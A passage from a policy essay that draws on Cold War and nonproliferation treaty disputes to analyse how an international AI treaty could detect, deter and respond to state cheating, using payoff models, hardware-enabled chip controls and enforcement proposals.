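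The United States brought up the radar in the Commission that year and publicly accused the Soviets in 1984. The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space. They also complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain, which Podvig and Woolf think had some technical merit as a complaint. Soviet officials privately knew that their radar contradicted the treaty. One of them, Vitaly Katayev, acknowledged this in a December 1986 note, which George Washington University has published in translation.

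The Soviets allowed three members of the US Congress to visit the radar in 1987. The visitors agreed that its location broke the rules, but most of what they saw suggested that it would be poor at managing a battle. It also looked poor at tracking satellites, which undermined the Soviet explanation that it was built for that purpose.

The pressure increased in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that a review of the treaty broke up that August after the Soviets refused to dismantle the radar. The United States said that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, and threatened to declare a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. In July, President Reagan's national security adviser had told him that his advisers were divided over that step (Powell's *Memorandum From the President's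 Assistant for National Security Affairs*). Officials also looked for a way to let the Soviets retreat gracefully, and a State Department memo to Secretary of State George Shultz suggested that the Soviets could dismantle the radar, reuse some of the equipment and join the United States in a statement about the treaty.

The next year, Mikhail Gorbachev gave in. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Americans in September 1989 that the station was an early-warning radar, and said the builders had chosen the site because it was convenient and saved money. Gorbachev promised to dismantle the station without conditions. Shevardnadze publicly called it "a clear violation" that October, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reports that workers had started taking it down by May 1990.

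The Commission kept the complaint under discussion for six years and helped the two sides agree on the facts, but it did not resolve it. Gorbachev conceded because he wanted a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and the Americans had told him that the Senate would probably not approve one while the radar was standing. Publicity added to the pressure on the Soviets but also made it harder for them to back down. One ambassador, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, said the Americans were determined to make the Russians "lose face".

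The United States could safely wait. Podvig and Woolf judge that the radar could not have contributed meaningfully to defending Soviet territory, so the United States did not need to take any military step to offset it. Even if that judgment were wrong, the Soviets would still have had to build the interceptors.

### Later disputes with Russia

START, the treaty Gorbachev wanted, came into force in 1994 and prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. The two missiles were essentially identical, but the new designation let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States decided not to object. START's consultative commission agreed that Russia would mark the launchers with paint and attach a red box to the missile container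 so that inspectors could tell the two apart.

Podvig and Woolf describe this as a useful compromise between governments that wanted the treaty to continue. But it also fits a common complaint about arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of such treaties, says Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process. The concession did little harm in 2007, when relations were tolerable and both countries still had large arsenals.

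The next dispute destroyed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the treaty. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The treaty's commission did not hold a formal meeting about the missile until late 2016, and the United States did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017. It shared some of its evidence with allies but never showed Russia the evidence that would have proved its case. By then neither government cared much for the treaty. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

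In 1979 Graybeal could not think of a case in which protecting intelligence sources had kept the Americans from explaining and defending a complaint. The INF dispute suggests that this had changed by then, or was never true of the hardest cases. Evidence about a hidden AI project would often come from spies or intercepted messages, and a government might be just as unwilling to show it to the state it accused.

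### Soviet biological weapons

Graybeal also told the senators that he did not believe the Soviets would sign an agreement they planned to cheat on, but they had signed one seven years earlier.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Britain's draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The whole programme became illegal when the convention came into force in 1975.

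The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to be civilian. At least seven or eight factories were kept ready to make thousands of tonnes of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviets had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

It is still unclear what the Soviet Union hoped to gain from its biological weapons. Its delivery systems could not reach the United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. The weapons might have helped in a major war, but the Soviet Union already had enough nuclear weapons to deter one. American intelligence may have added to Soviet suspicion, because the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to spread a false story that the United States had kept a secret programme after renouncing biological weapons in 1969. Leitenberg interviewed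 former Soviet officials and concluded that the story did not affect their decision. Spreading it was still reckless, because a government that thinks its rival is cheating has less reason to comply.

Outsiders had some warning in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain.

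In the spring of 1990, Britain and the United States privately asked the Soviet government to end the programme, and their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as 15 times over the following year or so. Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. According to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, a senior scientist in the programme gave a Soviet deputy foreign minister the draft of an official denial, and the deputy minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

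The two governments did not use the convention's formal complaint procedure, presumably because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while they were negotiating with him about Germany and nuclear weapons. (*Biological Weapons Convention*, an encyclopedia article, says that only Russia has ever used the procedure, in 2022, for a debunked accusation about Ukraine.) Gorbachev was also losing control of his country, and his military officials routinely lied to him, so the private approach may have failed partly because he could not have delivered what the two governments wanted.

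In 1992 the Americans got Gorbachev's successor, Boris Yeltsin, to admit publicly that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. Russia then agreed to let British and American inspectors visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

Aid worked better at the civilian sites than at the military ones. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat's laboratories to legitimate work, and the visits that came with the money gave them confidence that the conversion was real. The Multilateral Fund treats CFC factories in much the same way. Biopreparat's scientists needed jobs and their institutes needed money, but the army still had weapons research it wanted to protect, and no comparable payment persuaded it otherwise.

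### Iraq's hidden nuclear programme

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but before 1991 the treaty's inspectors mainly checked material that governments had declared. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found all the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb, some of them in other buildings at the same centre.

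Iraq's potential gain was much larger than in the Soviet cases. Coe and Vaynman report that both Saddam Hussein and the American government expected weapons of mass destruction, especially nuclear ones, to shift the balance of power radically in Iraq's favour. Iraq came very close to getting a bomb before the Gulf War. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it also began a crash programme to make one from its declared reactor fuel, hoping to finish before inspectors noticed the fuel was missing. A state with declared data centres might similarly be tempted to use them for a forbidden training run between inspections.

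Inspectors discovered the full programme only because Iraq lost the war. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and let inspectors look for them. A defector and satellite photographs helped the inspectors find hidden equipment. That June they photographed trucks carrying enrichment machinery away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July Iraq admitted to enriching uranium, and inspectors then dismantled the programme.

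The Agency changed its methods as a result. In 1992 its governing board confirmed that the Agency could demand special inspections at places a state had not declared. The Agency also began to use intelligence from member governments. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state declares much more of its nuclear industry and gives inspectors access to more sites, often at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces and test the samples for traces of nuclear material, which can reveal hidden nuclear work, but samples from a data centre would not reveal what its chips had computed.

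The new powers did not solve Iklé's problem. In 1993 the Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after samples and satellite pictures suggested that the government had lied about its plutonium. North Korea refused and announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision after talks with the United States, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had known for more than a decade that it was probably cheating. They tried aid, sanctions and negotiation, but a war to stop it could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. North Korea is probably the best historical example of a state that was caught breaking its promises and still kept what it had gained.

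### Why states refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman explain why states so often reject more intrusive inspections, which seem the obvious remedy for Soviet and Iraqi secrecy. In their model, one state could secretly arm and the other could respond by arming or going to war. An agreement requires that inspectors see enough to deter cheating without learning so much that their own government would rather use the information to attack than keep the agreement.

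If C is 10, K is 0 and T is 30, deterring a cheat takes a detection probability of 20/30, or 67%. The two governments would not reach an agreement if inspectors could reach only 50% before learning how to disable the state's defences, because no amount of access would satisfy both. Better technology could make an agreement possible by letting inspectors detect more cheating while learning less about everything else.

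Without this conflict between openness and security, Coe and Vaynman find that the two states can always reach an agreement, however large the temptation to cheat. If detection is certain and immediate, the cheating condition reduces to C ≥ K, and T no longer matters. A state that cheats ends up in the arms race that would have happened without a treaty, which both sides would rather avoid paying for. This is encouraging for an AI treaty, where T might be enormous. But it assumes that a state that keeps the agreement can respond to cheating as well as it could have without one. A government that had shut down its training runs, sold its chips or lost its researchers to other jobs would respond more slowly.

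Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because they would have needed inspectors to tell military aircraft factories from civilian ones. Britain opposed such inspections largely because they would have shown how weak its forces were.

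In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the INF treaty, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides eventually agreed on more limited inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, the Americans could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without learning the technical details of the permitted ones. Designers of AI treaties hope to do much the same with devices that report only whether a chip is following the rules.

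Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspections at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. The Americans took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. He was obstructing the inspectors because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections therefore never reassured the Americans, and their suspicion contributed to the 2003 war. An AI treaty could have the same problem if inspectors visited data centres that also served a country's armed forces or secret police.

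Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could help by telling each side only whether the other was complying. Both sides would have to believe that the inspectorate was impartial and free of the other's spies, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

### Arms control as a guide to AI

The American and Soviet governments kept a private channel for complaints, the Standing Consultative Commission, even as they prepared for war against each other. They used it through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the breakdown of nuclear negotiations in 1983. FAS's *Standing Consultative Commission Session Ends* (1996) records that the Commission finished its 52nd session in June 1996, more than four years after the Soviet Union dissolved. So hostility alone does not rule out handling suspected breaches quietly.

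The stakes in those disputes were lower than they would be if an AI lead were decisive, because a misplaced radar or a late dismantling changed almost nothing. Podvig and Woolf add that some of the treaties mostly ratified plans the two countries would have followed anyway. The ABM Treaty, for example, restricted defences that both sides had already found expensive and not very useful. Downs and colleagues would call such treaties shallow. INF and START required much deeper cuts, but relations had already improved when the two governments signed them.

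The biological programme is more worrying because it was large and stayed hidden for so long. A secret AI project that lasted 14 years would have about as much time as the one in the *AI 2040* scenario needs to reach superintelligence. A project with more than a million advanced chips would use far more electricity than a laboratory and should be easier to find. But governments did not discover the Soviet programme through any routine method, and they might again rely on a defector.

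The National Institute for Public Policy has published several arguments that arms control is a bad guide to AI because arms control itself failed. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) says that the United States wants stability while its rivals want to upset it, which makes meaningful agreements impossible. That is too strong, since the Soviet Union destroyed all its intermediate-range missiles under the INF treaty. The argument is more persuasive about when agreements are likely to last, because Gorbachev's concessions depended on political aims that later Russian leaders did not share.

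Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI doesn't suit the "count-and-cap" method of arms control, in which inspectors count weapons and compare the total with a limit. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help design a cyberattack at noon, and an inspector would see no difference in what the country owned. They also expect China to cheat while American law forced American companies to comply. (By their own account the AI model Claude wrote most of the section that makes the point about counting, after a conversation with one of them.)

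Nobody can count dangerous uses of AI, but most treaty proposals count chips, for much the same reason that SALT counted launchers. Graybeal recalled that American planners changed their focus from missiles to launchers around 1966 because satellites could see launchers more easily. Counting launchers still let the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile, much as better algorithms get more out of each chip.

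A low cap on chips would also restrict harmless uses. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the great powers between the wars, which could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell military trucks from civilian ones. The ban would have been easier to check, but the powers would have lost the economic value of cars and trucks. Governments that want AI for medicine and business may find a low cap on chips almost as unattractive.

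Dodge and Hochberg would rather the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing. They admit that the current controls often fail to do this. Better controls would require the United States to track many of the same chips as a treaty would, without any right to inspect data centres in China.

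## Treaty designs: helping, deterring or disabling a state in breach

When inspectors find a hidden data centre, the other members of the treaty have to decide what to do about it, and a government that is thinking about cheating will try to guess their decision in advance. The payoffs in Gan's model of an AI pause show how much depends on that guess. Complying is worth 2.5 (C) and undetected cheating is worth 3.2 (T). If the others catch a cheat, it ends up in an open race worth 1.0 (K). The following figures are a new calculation in which only K changes:

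| What the others do to a cheat | K | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Race and also impose sanctions | 0 | 22% |
| Race | 1.0 | 32% |
| Take it back on poor terms | 2.0 | 58% |
| Take it back on nearly full terms | 2.4 | 88% |
| Restore everything it had | 2.5 | 100% |

If the members restore everything to a state they catch cheating, it is no worse off than if it had complied. It still gains if they miss the project, so only certain detection can deter it. If they also give it aid that honest members don't get, its payoff from being caught (K) rises above its payoff from complying (C), and even certain detection won't deter it.

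Forgiveness alone is therefore enough only where states don't gain from cheating. By EPA's figures, that was true of CFCs in the United States, and the Multilateral Fund made it true for many poorer countries.

An AI treaty could still allow some leniency. In Gan's main example, the countries would pay for inspections that find at most 49% of secret projects within 12 months. That deters cheating as long as K is no higher than about 1.76, roughly halfway between an open race and full forgiveness. But after a year of the pause, the response window shrinks to 8.6 months, the same inspections find only 38% of projects in time, and K must be no higher than 1.36. Members would have to get stricter as the pause went on, which is awkward because governments usually relax after years without trouble.

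### Why keep a helping track at all

These figures assume that every state in breach meant to cheat. Under a real AI treaty, many would not have meant to.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require governments to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents on their territory, including those owned by small firms and private individuals. Some governments would miss a few. The rules would also keep changing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the limits might have to come down as algorithms improved. MIRI, the institute where they work, explains that the treaty's technical body could change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, and that the change would stand for 30 days unless the governing council objected. Such a change could put a university's previously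 legal computers in breach overnight.

Research rules are vaguer still. A scientist doing permitted work might stumble on a much more efficient way to train AI. The draft would have each state set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries, but scientists will use it only if they don't expect to be punished for what they report. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, partly to make them expensive for rogue states to hire. This is a facilitative measure, like the Western funding that gave Soviet weapons scientists civilian work.

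There is another reason for a helping track, which is that heavy penalties can keep honest states out. A simple model from August 2026 separates the decision to join from the decision to obey. It describes AI developers, but the same sums work for states. It needs six quantities:

- V is the value of membership.
- R is the cost of following the rules.
- G is the extra gain from secretly breaking them.
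- H is the cost of hiding the breach.
- F is the loss from a sanction.
- f is the chance that members sanction an honest state by mistake.

Here p is the chance that members sanction a cheat, and staying out is worth nothing. Following the rules beats cheating when

(p − f)F > G + R − H

and joining beats staying out when

V − R > fF

So the sanction has to be large enough to satisfy the first condition and small enough to satisfy the second. With the values in the model's example (V = 0.48, R = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10, p = 50% and f = 6%), any sanction between about 1.02 and 4.67 satisfies both. If f rose above 19%, no sanction would.

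These numbers are only illustrative, but suppose an inquiry before any sanction halved the mistakes, so that f fell to 3%, but also let off a fifth of the cheats, so that p fell to 40%. Sanctions between 1.22 and 9.33 would then work, a much wider range than without the inquiry.

The inquiry matters most when the prize is large. With G at 2 and no inquiry, no sanction would work, because it would have to exceed 4.77 to deter cheating and honest states would refuse to join if it were above 4.67. With the inquiry, sanctions between 5.7 and 9.3 would work, if the members could inflict that much damage. Harsh penalties are easier to accept when a procedure reliably clears honest states.

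### Telling an accident from a breakout

A treaty could therefore have two tracks, one to help states that are trying to comply but failing, and another to stop a breakout quickly. Somebody would have to decide which track each case belonged on.

The draft agreement has the most detailed procedure. A state with a concern notifies the state it suspects, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. The ozone procedure allows at least three months. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask an Executive Council for a short-notice inspection. The suspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. Meanwhile, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use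 of force. Scher and colleagues chose these short deadlines hoping that states would wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

The treaty's weak point is its Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. An inspection would need their consensus, with no exception for the state under suspicion, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. Under the ozone procedure, by contrast, a state under examination can't help write the recommendations. The AI treaty would partly make up for this by giving both countries unfiltered access to all of the technical body's data and letting each run its own verification. But if one of them concluded that the other was cheating and the Council deadlocked, the accuser would have to choose within days between tolerating the breach and acting alone.

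#### How a cheat could pose as honest

A state that cheats deliberately would choose a breach that looks like an accident. *Part III* of a series on hardware for AI agreements (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "missing chips problem", in which a government reports that some chips were lost in transit when it has really sent them to a secret data centre. Because chips do get lost, nobody can prove that the government is lying.

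One proposed remedy is to build chips that need a regularly renewed digital licence to run, so that members can stop renewing the licences of any that go missing. This does no further harm to a state that really lost its chips, but it ends the project of a state that hid them, unless that state has found a way around the licence. Members can therefore act before they know whether the loss was an accident.

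It is harder to tell whether work at a declared site is forbidden. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project points out that a company might disguise the training of a superintelligence as harmless alignment research, meaning research on making AI do what people intend. An auditor might not notice, and monthly visits would leave weeks unobserved. Under Plan A, research data centres would instead publish live logs of their activity, so that rival companies and foreign governments could look for problems. People inside a project are even more likely to know its purpose. The draft agreement offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and treats retaliation against them as a separate violation.

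The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose half of the cheats that members catch pass as honest and get everything back, while the other half end up in a race. K then averages 1.75, and deterring a breakout takes a detection probability of 48%, which is just about what the countries in Gan's example would pay for. If nine in ten could pass as honest, the required probability would be 82%, and the treaty would fail.

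The size of a violation is probably a better guide than its motive to how members should respond. A laboratory with 20 unregistered chips can wait for a committee, whatever its owners intended. A state could not assemble 500,000 H100-equivalents in an underground site by mistake, so members could agree in advance that any discovery above a certain size goes straight to the second track. A state could try to stay below that size by splitting its project into small pieces, so members would also have to add up its violations over time, including any that looked accidental.

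Even an honest explanation may not restore trust. Aarne and Petrie note that one secret data centre makes everyone wonder how many others there are. They suggest that the state in breach could accept more intrusive inspections for a while, and think recovery is possible if the breach hasn't given it too large an advantage.

### Sharing AI so that a breach gains less

Some proposals try to reduce the temptation itself. Plan A goes furthest. Kokotajlo describes four principles:

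- Governments ban rapid feedback loops in which AI improves AI.
- Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models.
- Other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders.
- If the deal collapses, the computing capacity that states have added since it began is destroyed.

*Introducing Plan A* adds that the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate and time, and that everyone in the world could use the resulting models. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

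MIRI's draft agreement offers less, because it would stop general AI from improving. Members could still develop specialised models, such as those for self-driving cars. The agreement would also give them access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially useful work, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members. Non-members would get no advanced chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. These benefits and restrictions resemble the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund and trade ban.

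Gan's payoffs suggest how much sharing would have to achieve. In the main example, a successful breakout brings total control over the world that AI creates. If rivals with good AI of their own could hold on to part of that control, leaving the cheat a share s, T would be

0.8 × (1 + 4s) − 0.8 = 3.2s

This falls below C once s is less than about 78%. If sharing reliably left the other members with a quarter of the control, cheating would therefore no longer be worthwhile, even if a breakout still had some value. Members could then forgive a breach almost as freely as members of the ozone treaty do.

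Whether shared AI can substitute for a breakout depends on what a government wants from breaking out. The refrigerant HFC-134a could replace CFC-12 because drivers wanted cool air and didn't care which chemical produced it. Similarly, a government that wants medical research and economic growth could get both from shared models. One that fears being left behind would gain some security from knowing that its rivals had nothing much better. But shared models wouldn't help a government that wants to dominate its rivals, because the rivals would have them too.

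To reassure states that fear domination, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading country could go further and use hardware in its weapons to prove that the weapons' AI would refuse to take part in an attack. They rank this among the most speculative ideas in their report. They also note that a weaker state might reject the offer, because the promise could cover only the weapons people can foresee, and by the time others appeared, that state might be too far behind to resist. It would do better to bargain early, while it still had military and economic leverage.

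#### Why the leader may refuse

The leading country gives up the most by sharing. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China with the concessions Washington is least likely to make, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to better AI under foreign inspection.

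Aarne and Petrie have a model that shows when a leader would refuse. They set the value of an agreement at 1 and the value of losing a race at 0. If winning is worth w, a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and a country expects to win with probability q, racing is worth

w × (1 − d) × q

They think 1.5 is a reasonable value for w, the payoff from winning the race, and that d, the risk of catastrophe, is at least 10%. If d is 10%, a country prefers the agreement when its chance of winning is below 74%. A leader that is 80% sure of winning expects 1.08 from a race and only 1 from the agreement, so it refuses to join. The laggard could persuade it to join with concessions worth a little more than 0.08. The leader would also join if it came to believe that the risk of catastrophe is 20%, which would lower the value of racing to 0.96.

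This encouraging result depends on a fairly small prize. With w at 4, the same leader would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 69%. The model also treats defeat as no better than extinction, which makes racing look less attractive than it probably is, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge.

One of Plan A's authors, replying to a critic of *AI 2040*, agrees that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming an unusually wise American government. Kokotajlo has since said that the United States should perhaps regulate its own companies first, then seek a deal if China raced ahead. He suggests requiring those companies to use 80% of their computing capacity to serve customers and 20% for research. He thinks this would also slow China, which would have less to copy.

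### Disabling a cheat's chips

Every proposal that lets states keep adding chips has to account for the treaty's possible collapse. Kokotajlo gives the example of two countries that are a year away from superintelligence when they sign in 2029. If they kept building data centres and the deal broke down in 2033, they might be only a month away. Forethought's critique of Plan A calls this danger "dry tinder".

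Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each country destroy the other's new data centres with little bloodshed. Kokotajlo would use two methods. Manufacturers could design new chips to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival government. The two countries could also build their data centres where the rival could seize them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the rival tried to seize a data centre, the staff would presumably destroy the chips to prevent their capture. Either way, the two countries would be left with roughly the chips they had before the deal.

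The switches protect mainly against open defection. A government that ordered its companies to start a forbidden training run could lose most of its chips before the run finished. But a secret project would use chips without switches in a place the rival doesn't know about, so Plan A relies on hidden projects being small. The switches help against a secret project only after someone finds it, by giving the other side a way to lower K.

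The threat also has to be believable, since each side expects the other to retaliate in kind. In Gan's main example, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting its own development and 0.6 by waiting. If years of accumulated chips raised the risk of catastrophe in a race from 40% to 60%, and nothing else changed, restarting would be worth only 0.4. The country would then wait, and a cheat could count on that. If both countries first lost their new chips and the risk fell back to 40%, restarting would again be worth 1.0, minus the economic damage. The threat is therefore believable as long as the damage is less than 0.4. Kokotajlo expects the damage to be significant at first and then to grow, so the threat would become less believable as economies came to depend on AI.

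Critics see other dangers. Friedman thinks that vulnerable data centres would tempt a government to strike first or to act on a false alarm. A data centre in Mongolia, unlike a submarine, can't survive a surprise attack and retaliate later. The critic of *AI 2040* points out that radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas a panel of experts who disagree with each other would have to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government might also destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips.

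Plan A also lacks a procedure for disputes that don't justify destroying anything. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how an AI might learn on the job. American regulators consider this dangerous, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban binding both countries. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose, still thought its choice was best, and would welcome a better proposal.

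A private commission like the one the United States and the Soviet Union used would be an obvious candidate. It could not have forced either side to give up on-the-job learning, but it could have separated the technical question of what the method did from the contest between the two leaders. Something like the ozone procedure would be most useful to Plan A here, because the plan has a great deal of transparency and a drastic last resort but little in between.

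#### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Aarne and Petrie discuss a more flexible control called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. This is a security processor that manufacturers would build into each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or prevent the chip from running certain computations.

These two abilities lead to different treaties. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips only report, and the other members decide how to respond to a state that breaks the rules. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training above a certain size without safety checks. They accept new rules only if all or most of the members have signed them digitally, so a government that wanted to abandon the agreement would have to start making chips without the processor, which takes time and which others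 might notice.

Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable than chips that block violations. If one state secretly found a flaw that unlocked its chips, the other states' chips would stay locked, and the cheating state could build a large lead while its rivals tried to unlock theirs. Under verification alone, its rivals could respond the same day, but every state's chips would also be available for a sudden race.

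They make an exception for cases where a state could win decisively within hours of breaking the rules, because no response would be fast enough. In 2025 they didn't consider this very plausible. Forethought's one-week breakout comes closer to this, though rivals with unlocked chips would still have some time to act.

Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, chip licences and data centres in third countries as ways to discourage withdrawal, but leave all of them out of their draft. They also considered shutting down existing chips and chip factories, so that a state that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. They decided against this to preserve the safe uses of AI, and rely instead on strong verification and political will. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a middle course that heavily restricts the supply of new chips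 and lets research continue. The commenter thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. It would also leave less computing capacity available if the deal collapsed.

### Racing, sanctions and force

If a treaty can neither remove the temptation to cheat nor disable a state that cheats, its members have to respond in some other way. In Gan's model, they restart their own AI development. The draft agreement is meant to prevent such a restart, so it relies on sanctions and force.

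Its article on "Protective Actions" starts with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, a member with credible evidence of a serious violation may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the site. The action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. The Council reviews each action and can punish a member that misused the article.

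Scher and colleagues spelled this out because they think states would act in self-defence anyway, and that clear rules would deter cheats better and make abuse less likely. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons in either case. MIRI also cites the sanctions on North Korea, which kept its nuclear weapons despite them. None of these cases shows that the United States would bomb a data centre in China, or that China would honour a promise not to retaliate.

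A threat of punishment deters a state less if the state doubts that the other members will carry it out. If inspectors have a 60% chance of finding its project in time, but the other members would act on the finding only half the time, the effective detection probability is 30%. In Gan's main example, that is just below the 32% needed to deter cheating, although the inspections would be more than adequate if members always acted. A harsher punishment somewhat lowers the probability needed, but threatening it may gain members nothing if it also makes them less willing to act.

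Friedman's main objection to Plan A is about this kind of commitment. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but it can't make the other members respond or give a later government a reason to stay in once technology and the balance of power have changed. Friedman also doubts that an American president could deliver what Plan A requires, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property and the Senate has to approve treaties. According to Friedman, Plan A puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%.

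The draft agreement tries to keep states committed by making it very hard to leave. A state must give 12 months' notice, and in that time it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, the other states may still attack any project they think is heading towards superintelligence. This fits Barrett's argument that a treaty has to punish leaving as well as cheating. But a government that knows it can't keep its chips if it leaves will be much more reluctant to join, particularly if it is ahead in AI.

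Friedman would start smaller, with limited inspections of declared civilian data centres, joint tests for a few catastrophic capabilities, concessions that each side could take back, and an outside body to settle disputes. Such a treaty would not stop a determined breakout, but it would let governments practise telling accidents from cheating while their mistakes would still do little harm. A mild procedure for handling breaches would suit it, because a state would gain little by breaking it.
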